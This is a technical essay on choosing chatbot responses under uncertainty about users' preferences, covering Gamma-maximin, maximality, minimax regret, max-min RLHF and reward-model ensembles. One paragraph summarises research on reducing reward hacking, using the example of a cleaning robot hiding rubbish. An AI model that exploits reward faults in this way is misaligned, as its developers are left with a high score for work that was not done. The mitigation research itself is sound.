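Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first filter, since it never removes a maximal or E-admissible option. For five responses this saves no work. With 100 responses, maximality requires solving 9,900 programs, but if interval dominance cuts the list to 10, the two steps together require 289. Nakharutai and colleagues also solve each program faster by starting from a shared solution and stopping once the answer is clear. In their simulations on randomly generated bets, this was faster than the standard algorithms when the number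 of judgements defining the credal set was no larger than the numbers of options and outcomes, but not when the number of judgements was much larger.

These theorems and simulations concern bets with known payoffs, not learned rewards. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) formulates Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility for a classifier, where the options left after applying a rule are the labels an input might have.

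### Objections to judging by the worst case

Gamma-maximin never rejects a response that is best for every admissible $w$. Suppose A beats C at every weight in a closed set. At the weight where A does worst, C does worse still, so C's lower expectation is below A's. If the set isn't closed, the two can tie, as Schervish and colleagues point out, but a tie doesn't rule out A. For example, if $w$ must be above 0.45 but can be arbitrarily close to it, A always beats C, yet both have a lower expectation of 4.5.

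But Gamma-maximin can reject a response that is better at most weights. It chooses C over A, even though A is up to 2.5 points better than C, at most 1.5 points worse, and ahead for every $w$ above 0.45. Bradley gives a more extreme example. One bet pays £1 if the next toss of a coin lands heads. Another pays £1.01 if the next ten tosses all land heads, and a penny otherwise. If the coin's bias could be anything, the lower expectation is zero for the first bet and one penny for the second, so Gamma-maximin chooses the second. So does the Hurwicz rule for any $\alpha$, because the second bet's upper expectation is also a penny higher. For a fair coin, the first bet is worth 50 pence and the second about one penny.

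Minimax regret handles this example better. It picks the first bet, which is worth at most a penny less than the second, while the second can be worth about 69 pence less than the first. Troffaes thinks Gamma-maximin is appropriate for someone who only wants the most pessimistic solution. That person would give up 49 pence in expectation if the coin were fair, in order to be sure of a penny.

Gamma-maximin also depends on where each group's reward scale starts, which comparisons don't determine, as Shirali and colleagues pointed out. Suppose we add 10 to the second group's scores. A now scores 10 with both groups, so its expected score is always 10. C's lower expectation is 7.5 and B's is 6, so Gamma-maximin now selects A instead of C. Gamma-maximax, Hurwicz and interval dominance can also give different results, because they too evaluate each response separately. The shift doesn't affect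 maximality, E-admissibility or minimax regret, because they compare responses at the same $w$ and the added points cancel out.

Doubling the second group's scores changes more of the results. Gamma-maximin and minimax regret then both choose B, and maximality drops C. Only E-admissibility gives the same answer as before, and a large enough multiplier would change that too. A developer who trusts the differences within each group's scores, and has some reason to think they are comparable between groups, can use minimax regret, maximality or E-admissibility. Gamma-maximin also requires the groups' scores to have a common zero point.

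Bradley also objects that Gamma-maximin violates independence, the condition that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't change how they compare. Gamma-maximin ranks C above A because their lowest expected values are 4.5 and 3. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the user gets B, and the developer chooses between A and C for when the user doesn't. Half A and half B is worth 5 for every $w$, but half C and half B can be worth as little as 3.75, so Gamma-maximin now ranks A above C. This reversal can be defended as sensible hedging, because mixing A with B removes the effect of the uncertainty about $w$ and mixing C with B does not. But it causes trouble when someone makes several choices in a row.

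A cautious rule can still accept a serious risk if the size of that risk is known. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) raises this objection to Gamma-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility, which all evaluate options by their expectations. Consider a sixth response that scores 10 for 99% of the users in each group and −400 for the other 1%. Its expected score is 5.9 for every $w$, so both Gamma-maximin and minimax regret would choose it over C. These rules guard against ignorance of $w$, but the 1% chance of disaster is known. The paper therefore uses one parameter for the weight given to bad outcomes and a separate one for the credal set.

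### Compromises and coin tosses

The choice between maximality and E-admissibility depends on whether C is an acceptable response. An even lottery between A and B has an expected score of 5 for every $w$, so it always beats C. Troffaes makes the same observation about one of his six bets and suggests that perhaps we should not count that bet as optimal.

Schervish and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the credal set is closed and convex, and an option is not best under any probability in the set. Then some lottery among options that are each best under some probability in the set has a higher expected score than that option under every probability in the set. A graph of expected score against $w$ shows why this holds in the example. The line for A rises from 3 to 7, the line for B falls from 7 to 3, and they cross at 5. Every lottery between A and B is a line through the crossing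 point. The even lottery is the flat one, and C is a flat line below it.

Walley showed that maximality and E-admissibility agree for closed credal sets when lotteries are available. They also agree whenever there are only two options. Schervish and colleagues construct exceptions in which part of the set's boundary is missing, but a developer is unlikely to encounter one.

Bradley nevertheless prefers maximality. He sees no reason why the lottery should count against C if nobody is offering it. He also thinks that an option that survives against each of two rivals separately should survive when both are present. E-admissibility violates this condition because C is best for some $w$ when A is the only alternative and for some $w$ when B is, but for no $w$ when both are available.

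Bradley's first argument is weaker for a chatbot, because a chatbot's policy is already a lottery over responses. Gamma-maximin and minimax regret would both choose the even lottery if it were an option, since its lowest expected score is 5 and its largest regret is 2. But the lottery gives each user a response worth either 10 or 0 to that user, while C gives everyone 4.5. A developer who dislikes that inequality has a reason to choose C, though an expected score can't represent that reason.

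### When an extra response changes the choice

Suppose the developer considers only A and C. The largest regret is 1.5 for A and 2.5 for C, so minimax regret selects A. If she adds B to the list, the largest regret of A rises to 4, and the rule selects C instead, even though she never shows B.

Levi's own proposal has the opposite problem. He recommended applying E-admissibility first, then using Gamma-maximin to break ties among the remaining options. When only A and C are available, both are E-admissible and the tie-breaker selects C. Adding B makes C inadmissible and leaves A and B tied. A developer who uses either method to choose among a few sampled responses could therefore switch between A and C depending on whether the sample includes B.

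Bradley counts this as a fault in both methods. Nehring (2009) disagrees in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, arguing that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness, that robust choice inherently depends on context, and that it may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. This argument has some force for regret. When B is available, an expected score of 7 is achievable at $w=0.3$, which makes the 3 that A would get there harder to justify. Adding a useless response has no such effect, because regret changes only if the new response is better than all the others at some weight.

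Gamma-maximin scores each response separately, so the scores don't depend on the other options. But separate scoring also means that adding 10 points to one group's scale could change which response it chooses. Maximality avoids both problems. It compares two responses at the same $w$, so the added points cancel, and any response it keeps is still kept when others are removed from the list. However, it often leaves more than one response.

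### Too many survivors

Maximality can keep very poor options. If C were worth only 3.1 to each group, maximality would still keep it, because A falls to 3 at one end of the range and B does at the other. E-admissibility would reject C, but both rules keep Bradley's bet on ten heads in a row, which is better by a penny if the coin never lands heads.

Jon Williamson, who also objects to the precision of the endpoints, argues that incomparable options lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the ability to represent incomparable options is one of the reasons for using sets. This is a good defence of sets as a model of belief, but it is less helpful to a developer whose system must produce an answer.

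Bradley responds by expecting less from the rules. He compares applying maximality to a vegetarian rejecting every dish that contains meat. The rejected dishes have a definite fault, but the remaining ones are not necessarily equally good. On this view, failing maximality is enough reason to reject a response, but showing a response takes more justification than passing. He finds some flaw in every rule that narrows the choice further, although he thinks maximality will often be enough when the probabilities are only moderately imprecise.

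Another possible objection is that maximality ignores how much of the set favours each option. If $w$ could be anything from 0.44 to 0.9, A would be worse than C only for a small range of the lowest weights, and by at most 0.1 points, but 4.5 points better at the highest weight. Maximality would still leave them unranked. A developer who finds such low weights implausible could remove them, or could grade the members of the set by reliability, as a rule by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin does. But grading every weight brings back much of the precision that the set was meant to avoid, and minimax regret already chooses A here without grades.

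The standard rules that return several options don't limit how many they return, and a long list is hard to choose from. *Regret-based budgeted decision rules under severe uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) proposes rules that use regret to return no more options than a limit fixed in advance. These would suit an assistant that shows a user two or three alternatives, though the limit reflects the user's patience, not the evidence about $w$.

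When a rule returns several options, the value of more information is also harder to calculate. Under Gamma-maximin, the developer can count on 4.5 points by showing C. If she learned $w$ exactly from a survey, she could show the better of A and B and count on at least 5, so by this measure the survey is worth 0.5 points per user. E-admissibility returns both A and B without choosing between them, so there is no single starting value from which to calculate the gain. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains that maximality, interval dominance and E-admissibility need an extra convention for selecting or reporting options before information has a single value.

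### How the width of the set decides the answer

Gamma-maximin chooses C when $w$ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, but not for every range. If $w$ lies between 0.46 and 0.54, A and B tie for first place, each with a lower expectation of 4.6. Gamma-maximin switches when the range narrows to 0.45 to 0.55, as does minimax regret.

The width of the set often depends on a convention. Suppose the developer surveys 100 users and finds that 50 belong to the first group. A 95% confidence interval for $w$ runs from about 0.40 to 0.60, so Gamma-maximin chooses C. A 60% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.54, so it chooses A or B. The survey is the same in both cases, and it doesn't determine the confidence level. Sets taken from trained models have a similar weakness. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* points out that existing credal predictors get their sets from disagreement among models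 trained on the same data, so the width depends on the training procedure rather than on the case being decided.

A Bayesian has to make a similar choice when she picks a prior, so this doesn't by itself favour a single probability. The developer can at least report the threshold, as in "Show C unless the first group's share is known to within five percentage points of one half", so that other people can check it and disagree with it. She could also survey about 400 users, which would bring the 95% interval just inside that threshold if the split stayed even.

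Troffaes also points out that under maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance, narrowing the set can only remove options, so nothing the developer has discarded comes back when she learns more about $w$. Under Gamma-maximin, discarded options can return. When the range narrows to 0.46 to 0.54, the developer would replace C with two responses that the rule had previously excluded. This is reasonable if C was a precaution against ignorance that has now gone, but it also means that a Gamma-maximin choice offers less guidance about what to do after the next survey.

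The same switch shows that Gamma-maximin may give a minority little protection. With $w$ between 0.46 and 0.54, it allows the developer to show everyone A, which is worth nothing to about half of them. The rule protected the second group only while the developer was unsure how large it was. If she wants to protect each group regardless of its size, she has to admit every $w$ from 0 to 1, whatever the survey found. The lower expectation of a response is then its score with the group that likes it less, and Gamma-maximin chooses C again. But the width of that set now reflects her decision to judge each response by the group it serves worst, rather than how little she knows about her users.

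## Training a policy against a set of reward functions

A developer who wants to judge a chatbot by the group it serves worst can train one policy against several reward functions at once, instead of choosing among finished responses. Other developers use nearly the same mathematics because they believe that one correct reward exists but don't trust any single model of it. They train against several models to stop the policy from exploiting the errors of one. Rules designed to prevent such exploitation can give odd results when the reward functions represent different people's preferences.

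### The worst-case objective

Let $r_g$ be the reward function of group $g$. Max-min training looks for the policy that does best by its worst-served group, after the usual penalty for drifting from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This applies Gamma-maximin to whole policies. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed it for language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They also proved that a policy trained on one pooled reward gives a group less reward than a policy trained for that group alone. Their lower bound on this loss is higher for groups that are small or have unusual preferences.

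The lowest value in a list is also the lowest weighted average of the list, so the minimum over groups can become a minimum over weights $\alpha_g$ that add up to 1. For fixed weights, the problem is ordinary RLHF with the reward $\sum_g\alpha_g r_g$, and we already have a formula for its best policy. The objective is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, so we can exchange the maximum and the minimum. The max-min policy is therefore the ordinary RLHF policy for whichever weights minimise

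$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\Big(\tfrac1\beta\sum_g\alpha_g r_g(x,y)\Big).$$

Suppose response A is worth 10 to the first group and 0 to the second, B is worth 0 and 10, the reference policy shows them equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. The expression equals 9.31 with all the weight on either group and 5 with equal weights. The worst weights are therefore half and half, and the trained policy shows A and B equally often. This example contradicts the claim in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) that the worst weights always fall on a single group, which would let a developer identify that group with one calculation and skip the search. The expression is convex in the weights, so its lowest point can lie between the groups. All the weight does fall on one group if that group scores every response lower than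 the others do.

### Updating weights and policy in turn

At each step, the algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues estimates how well the current policy serves each group, then updates the policy towards the reward of the worst-served group. If the policy starts to show A more often, the second group becomes the worst served and the next update favours B, so the policy stays close to an even mix.

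Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, change the weights more gradually. They work with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, so in place of a group's reward they use $L_g$, the policy's loss on that group's comparisons. Each round has two steps:

$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\frac{\alpha_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_k\alpha_k\,e^{\eta L_k}},\qquad\text{then move }\theta\text{ to reduce }\sum_g\alpha_g L_g(\theta).$$

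The policy's parameters are $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, one round with $\eta=0.5$ makes the weights 0.55 and 0.45. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the first group's weight would reach 0.88. The actual algorithm samples one comparison at a time and adjusts for the size of each group's dataset, so a group doesn't lose influence by supplying fewer labels. Ramesh and colleagues prove that averaging the first $T$ sets of parameters gives a policy whose worst-group loss is within an error proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ of the lowest possible. The proof requires a bounded, convex loss, so it applies when only the last layer of a language model is trained, but not when the whole model is.

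Ramesh and colleagues' method differs from max-min RLHF because it includes the user's group in the prompt. A policy that sees the group can show A to the first group and B to the second, so one response no longer has to serve both. If the policy is flexible enough, every group gets its own best policy, and the weights affect only how training reaches it. Ramesh and colleagues rely on this when they show that the robust and ordinary objectives have the same optimal policy. The method therefore suits a developer who will know each user's group, but it doesn't determine what to show users whose group is unknown.

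### One minimum per response, or one for the policy

A simpler method gives each response the lowest of its scores and trains the policy on that score. The developer has a single reward again, so she can keep her existing training code, but this method can produce a different policy. Suppose we add a response C that is worth 4.5 to both groups, and the reference policy produces all three responses equally often.

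| Where the developer takes the minimum | Trained policy at $\beta=1$ | Expected reward for each group |
|---|---|---|
| For each response | 98% C, 1% A, 1% B | 4.51 |
| For the whole policy | 38% A, 38% B, 23% C | 4.88 |

The lowest scores are 0 for A, 0 for B and 4.5 for C, so the first method almost always shows C. The second method can mix A and B, since each group's gains from one make up for its losses from the other. As $\beta$ falls, the second method's probability of showing C approaches 0 and each group's expected reward approaches 5.

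The first method uses a reward function that no group has. It takes A's score from the second group and B's from the first, as if users might dislike both. Taking the minimum for each response is equivalent to taking the minimum for the whole policy over a larger set of reward functions, which includes every one we can build by choosing a group separately for each response.

The policy-level minimum also averages over prompts. A policy that shows A on half the prompts and B on the rest gives each group an average reward of 5 without randomising on any prompt. That may be a fair compromise, but it could also mean that one group gets bad answers to all of its medical questions and good answers to all of its coding questions. A developer who objects to this can apply the minimum separately to each kind of prompt, but this rules out some exchanges that both groups would accept.

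### Where each reward starts

As with Gamma-maximin over single responses, adding a constant to all of one model's rewards for a prompt can change either kind of minimum without changing the choices that model predicts. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), a paper on reward-model ensembles, therefore calls the minimum and the median across models "meaningless" when the models' constants differ.

Suppose the first model scores A at 2 and B at 0, and the second scores A at 0 and B at 1. A and B both have a minimum score of 0. If we lower both of the second model's scores by 1, B has the higher minimum. If we instead lower both of the first model's scores by 2, A has the higher minimum. Neither change affects any predicted choice. The last column below, which ignores the KL penalty, shows that the policy-level minimum has the same problem.

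| Zero point | First model (A, B) | Second model (A, B) | Lowest scores (A, B) | Per-response choice | Share of A, policy-level minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | Tie | 1/3 |
| Second model lowered by 1 | 2, 0 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | B | 0 |
| First model lowered by 2 | 0, −2 | 0, 1 | 0, −2 | A | 1 |
| Average of A and B set to 0 | 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −1 | A | 1/2 |

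A weighted average of the models avoids the problem. Subtracting a variance penalty from the average brings it back, because added constants change the variance across models.

The usual remedy is to give all the models a shared reference point. *Helping or Herding?* adds a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each comparison towards zero, which roughly produces the last row of the table. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) subtracts the value of a reference policy, because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

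Scoring the reference response at 0 under every model is reasonable if the models all estimate one correct reward, because the reference then has only one true value. If the models represent different groups, it assumes that every group finds the reference equally good. It also favors the reference. In the second row of the table, both models score B at 0, so B is the reference and the policy always chooses it. The same happens with A in the third row. Under the policy-level minimum, the reference always scores 0 with every group, so a policy can beat it only by making every group better off, and any group that would lose from a change can veto it. Using the existing chatbot as the reference therefore protects the status quo, including any unfairness it already has.

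Other papers set the zero point by making the rewards of all options add up to zero. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) interprets the resulting reward as the log-odds of beating an average option. However, this average depends on which options are included. Suppose we add a response D that the first model scores at −5 and the second at 0.5. After centring, A's lowest score is −0.5, B's is 0.5 and D's is −4, so the per-response choice switches from A to B. D scores too low to be chosen, but adding it lowers the first model's average, which raises that model's centred scores for A and B.

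Another solution is to use regret, which measures each group's loss relative to its own favourite response, so any constant added to a group's rewards cancels. In the example, the policy that minimises the largest regret shows A two thirds of the time, wherever the zeros are set. This approach treats each group as equally satisfied when it gets its favourite, and it still assumes that a unit of reward means the same to every group. Doubling the first model's scores, for example, would raise the share of A to four fifths.

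### From ten scores to one

When the set of reward functions represents uncertainty about a single correct one, a developer can average them, take their minimum, or subtract a penalty for their variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three methods from one formula.

Let $p$ be the distribution of possible rewards for a response, such as the scores of ten equally weighted models. Imagine an opponent who replaces $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the response look worse, but has to pay for moving away from $p$. The response's *effective reward* is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

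$$\tilde r=\min_Q\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To solve this, define $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which is $p$ tilted towards low rewards. Taking logarithms gives $\ln p=\ln Q^*+r/\beta+\ln Z$. If we substitute this into the KL term, the expected rewards cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)-\beta\ln Z.$$

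The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero when $Q=Q^*$. The minimum is therefore

$$\tilde r=-\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\dots$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $p$ and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. When $\beta$ is very large, moving away from $p$ costs the opponent too much and the effective reward is the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the opponent can put all the probability on the worst model, which gives the minimum. If $p$ is a bell curve, the variance formula is exact.

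Suppose eight of the ten models score a response at 3 and two score it at −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| $\beta$ | Effective reward | Variance formula | Weight of the two low models in $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 93% |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 | almost 100% |

At $\beta=0.25$, the variance formula gives a value far below −1, the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues warn about this but still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because a few models give little information about the finer shape of $p$. With five models, even the estimated variance has a typical error of about 71%. The full formula is no safer, since one low score can dominate it when $\beta$ is small.

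Hahami and colleagues set the opponent's $\beta$ equal to the one in the KL penalty, which avoids having another parameter to tune, although they say the two need not be equal. They also derive an optimistic counterpart to the formula, $\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, by treating the policy as the result of Bayesian inference. This version rewards uncertainty instead of penalising it, and at $\beta=1$ it scores the same response at 2.78. Since the mathematics allows either version, the reason to choose the pessimistic one is to protect against errors in the reward model. The paper is theoretical, and they trained no policies.

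### When the low scores come from people

If the ten scores are estimates of one correct reward, the two low ones suggest a 20% chance that the response is bad. Caution makes sense, and better data could show whether the response is bad. If each score instead describes a tenth of the users, the response will certainly serve a fifth of them badly. The formula gives the same effective reward in both cases.

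How much the minority counts therefore depends on $\beta$. Suppose a bland alternative is worth 1 to everyone. The divisive response beats it at $\beta=10$, where it scores 2.06, but loses at $\beta=1$, where it scores 0.54. Developers normally choose $\beta$ to limit how far the policy drifts from the reference, without regard to fairness.

The formula also doesn't account for which people gave the low scores. Suppose two prompts each have a response that 80% of users score at 3 and 20% score at −1. The same 20% might give the low score both times, and so average −1, or a different 20% might give it each time, in which case nobody averages below 1. The effective rewards are identical in both cases because the formula is applied to each response separately. The policy-level minimum over groups would differ, provided the developer had identified the people who give the low score both times.

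Penalising disagreement does not always help minorities. Suppose a response gives an explanation in a minority's own language, with a short translation that other users find slightly annoying. If the response is worth 10 to the minority, who are a fifth of users, and 1 to everyone else, its mean reward is 2.8, but its effective reward at $\beta=1$ is only 1.22. A response worth 1.5 to everyone would have a higher effective reward.

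*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) deliberately reduces the reward for an action when an ensemble's value estimates differ or when human ratings differ, on the assumption that both kinds of disagreement tend to accompany a faulty reward. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting faults in the reward rather than by doing the task well. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests on gridworlds and simulated robots, but the "human" ratings came from three synthetic annotators. The assumption is plausible for a cleaning robot that may be hiding rubbish, but when half of readers love a poem and half hate it, the disagreement accurately reflects their tastes and the reward may have no fault.

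### Experiments with separate groups

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried max-min training on GPT-2 with film reviews. Simulated annotators preferred positive text in 80% of the data and short text in the other 20%. Training on a single pooled reward produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This shows the method can recover a neglected preference, but a review can easily be both positive and short, so the groups had little need to compromise.

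They then used Tulu2-7B, a larger language model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The data recorded who gave each label but not which group each annotator belonged to. The researchers fitted two reward models by repeatedly assigning each annotator to the model that better explained their choices, then retraining each model on the labels from its assigned annotators. After four rounds, every annotator was in the right group. However, the simulation contained exactly two groups, and the researchers had set the algorithm to find two.

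A single reward model predicted about 70% of one group's choices correctly when the two groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the other group outnumbered it ten to one. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the trained policy's response to the original model's for three simulated pairs of groups.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
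| Two rewards, max-min | 57.5% and 60.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% | 57.8% and 55.6% |
| One reward, equal groups | 56.0% and 52.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% |
| One reward, ten to one | 55.1% and 45.1% | 54.0% and 46.0% | 56.0% and 45.0% |

The middle row is a fairer comparison than the last row, which makes max-min training look most impressive, because the researchers describe fitting their two rewards to equally sized groups. The gains over the middle row run from 0.8 to 8 percentage points. The test used only 50 prompts, so chance alone typically moves a win rate by about seven points. All the differences favor max-min training, which is encouraging, but most are too small to be convincing individually.

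Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from real people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan rather than on comparisons of chatbot responses. They trained it to prefer each country's most popular answer to another answer picked at random, which discards disagreement within each country. Their group-robust method improved loss and accuracy for the worst-performing country and narrowed the gap between countries. They report little advantage over ordinary training when the groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

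The max-min experiments on conflicting preferences use simulated annotators, and in the experiment with real groups, the policy is given the identity of the group it is answering. Neither tests what happens when real people with opposed tastes have to share one policy.

### Experiments with uncertain rewards

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, tested a cautious reward on a full-sized chatbot. They trained a reward model with five output layers, or heads, on two large preference datasets. Each head gives a mean and a standard deviation, and the mean from the most confident head serves as the main reward. The policy then maximises

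$$\lambda\,J_{\text{main}}+(1-\lambda)\,J_{\text{worst}},$$

where $J_{\text{main}}$ is the usual RLHF objective with the main reward and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is its lowest value over the set of heads. The paper defines this minimum for the whole policy, but in practice the researchers select the lowest of the heads' rewards.

The experiments started from Llama 3 8B and compared the results with ordinary training ($\lambda=1$) on benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and arithmetic. After 200 training steps, average accuracy was 0.99% higher with $\lambda=0.4$ and 1.40% higher with $\lambda=0.6$. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.42% and 2.03%. By then, ordinary training had made the model worse at some tasks, including a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate test, training on the lowest head scored higher than training on the highest head on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

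Part of the gain may come from a weaker reward signal. Yan and colleagues note that taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards. The lowest of five independent scores from the same bell curve, for example, varies about a third less than a single score. Dividing all rewards by a constant has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying $\beta$ by that constant, so ordinary training with a higher $\beta$ might achieve some of the same improvement. The researchers' test with random rewards fits this explanation, since constant rewards damaged the model least, random rewards damaged it most, and the minimum of several random rewards fell in between.

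However, a higher $\beta$ cannot fully replace a better reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last-resort hedge because it limits the damage from a wrong reward without correcting the reward. An experiment would have to tune $\beta$ for each method to separate the effect of a better reward from that of a stronger KL penalty. The benchmarks also have correct answers, so these gains are evidence about errors in reward models, not about fairness between people.

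Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, put an interval around each response's reward, from $\hat r-\kappa$ to $\hat r+\kappa$. The worst case is always the lower end, so the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\kappa(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

A developer can get this policy from an already trained one by multiplying each response's probability by $e^{-\kappa/\beta}$, where $\kappa$ is the response's uncertainty penalty, and rescaling. With $\beta=0.1$, a response whose penalty is 0.2 higher than another's has its odds against that response cut to about a seventh of what they were. The penalty is larger for responses with few comparisons, or with only indirect links to the others. It depends on how many times annotators compared each pair, not on how they voted. If the list contains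 only two responses, both get the same penalty and the policy doesn't change, whether the vote was unanimous or evenly split.

In a gridworld with risky and safe actions, the method earned an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for ordinary direct preference optimisation, and violated safety constraints 73% less often. The language-model test was much less encouraging. The researchers reweighted the outputs of a half-billion-parameter model according to how ambiguous each comparison was. The model ranked the two responses correctly 58% of the time both before and after reweighting. The average gap between their log-probabilities grew from 21.97 to 23.05, which is an improvement only if the extra confidence is justified.

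### Outliers, small groups and average quality

One extreme model can largely determine the result of a cautious rule. Suppose nine models score a response at 3 and one scores it at −10. The mean is 1.7, the minimum is −10, and the effective reward at $\beta=1$ is −7.7. Xu and colleagues use a milder measure called *conditional value at risk*, the average over only the worst part of the distribution. Over the worst half of these scores, it is 0.4. The median is 3, the same as it would be without the outlier.

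Taking the median is sensible if the outlier is a failed training run, but if the outlier represents a tenth of the users, taking the median ignores the people whom the response would harm most. No rule, however cautious, can correct an error that all the models in the ensemble share. For example, if every model overrates long answers, the minimum of their scores will also be too high for those answers.

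Max-min training is equally sensitive to how the developer draws the groups. With A, B and C as before, an even mix of A and B gives both groups 5. Suppose one user in a thousand finds both A and B worthless but scores C at 4.5. If the developer treats these users as a third group, the best policy for the worst-off group is to show C every time, which lowers everyone else's score by half a point. If she leaves them in the larger groups, they have almost no influence. Her choice makes this much difference because the max-min rule ignores how many users are in each group.

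Maximizing the minimum reward also fails when one group dislikes every response equally. If that group's reward is always −5 and every other group's is higher, the minimum is −5 whatever the policy does. Only the KL penalty then affects training, so the policy stays at the reference policy. Measuring regret instead of reward avoids this, because a group that is indifferent between all the responses has no regret.

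Protecting the worst-off group can also greatly reduce other users' rewards. If 95% of users belong to the first group, always showing A gives an average reward of 9.5, while an even mix of A and B gives 5. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a pure worst-case objective may lower average performance, and they suggest a parameter for balancing average and worst-case performance. The best policy can jump abruptly as such a parameter changes. If $\lambda$ is the weight on the average and $1-\lambda$ the weight on the worst-off group, then without a KL penalty the best policy in this example is an even mix for every $\lambda$ below about 0.53 and always A for every $\lambda$ above it. The KL penalty smooths the jump, but a developer who tries only a few values of $\lambda$ could still miss the intermediate policies.

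*MPO* (2025) says that max-min training is also unstable in practice, because its objectives compete, and computationally demanding, because it uses several reward models. The paper proposes combining policies after training instead, which takes less compute.

Much of the loss of quality comes from fixing one set of weights before a user asks anything. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares a policy trained for one weighting of several criteria with a system that picks responses after learning the weights. It proves that when the KL penalty is weak, the policy does worse than the system under any other weighting that favours different responses. Max-min training has this weakness too, because it produces the ordinary policy for one particular set of weights. In the example, the even mix gives each user an expected reward of 5. If the chatbot could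 find out which group a user belongs to, perhaps by asking one question first, it could show A to the first group and B to the second, and every user would get a reward of 10.

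## Updating the set and choosing over time

A chatbot that asks a user a question before choosing a response has to revise its probabilities when she answers. With a credal set, the usual method is *generalised Bayesian updating*, which applies Bayes' rule to each member separately and keeps all the results. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$, the new set of probabilities is

$$\mathcal{C}(H\mid E)=\Big\{\frac{p(H\cap E)}{p(E)}:\ p\in\mathcal{C},\ p(E)>0\Big\}.$$

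Most of the theory concerns idealised reasoners and bettors, and the experiments use simulated slot machines rather than reward models.

### How answers narrow the set

Suppose the chatbot starts with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 that the user belongs to the first group. It shows her several pairs like A and B, where the first group picks A 90% of the time and the second group picks it 30% of the time. A choice of A is three times as likely from the first group, so it triples the odds that she belongs to that group, for every probability in the set. A choice of B is seven times as likely from the second group, so it divides those odds by seven. If her choices are independent once we know her group, the intervals are as follows.

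| Her choices | Probability that she is in the first group | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.40 |
| A | 0.56 to 0.88 | 0.31 |
| A, A | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.16 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.02 |
| A, A, B | 0.36 to 0.75 | 0.39 |

Four choices of A almost settle the question, but two choices of A and one of B leave the interval about as wide as it was. Every answer multiplies the highest and lowest odds in the set by the same number, so the highest are always 5.4 times the lowest. The interval narrows only when the answers move all the probabilities in the set towards 0 or 1. An interval for a proportion narrows more easily. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, describes how a wide interval for a coin of unknown bias normally narrows with repeated tosses, even if the coin turns out to be fair.

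### A set that never narrows

If the chatbot starts with every probability from 0 to 1, no number of answers will narrow the interval. After $n$ choices of A, a member that began at $q$ has moved to

$$\frac{3^n q}{1+(3^n-1)\,q}.$$

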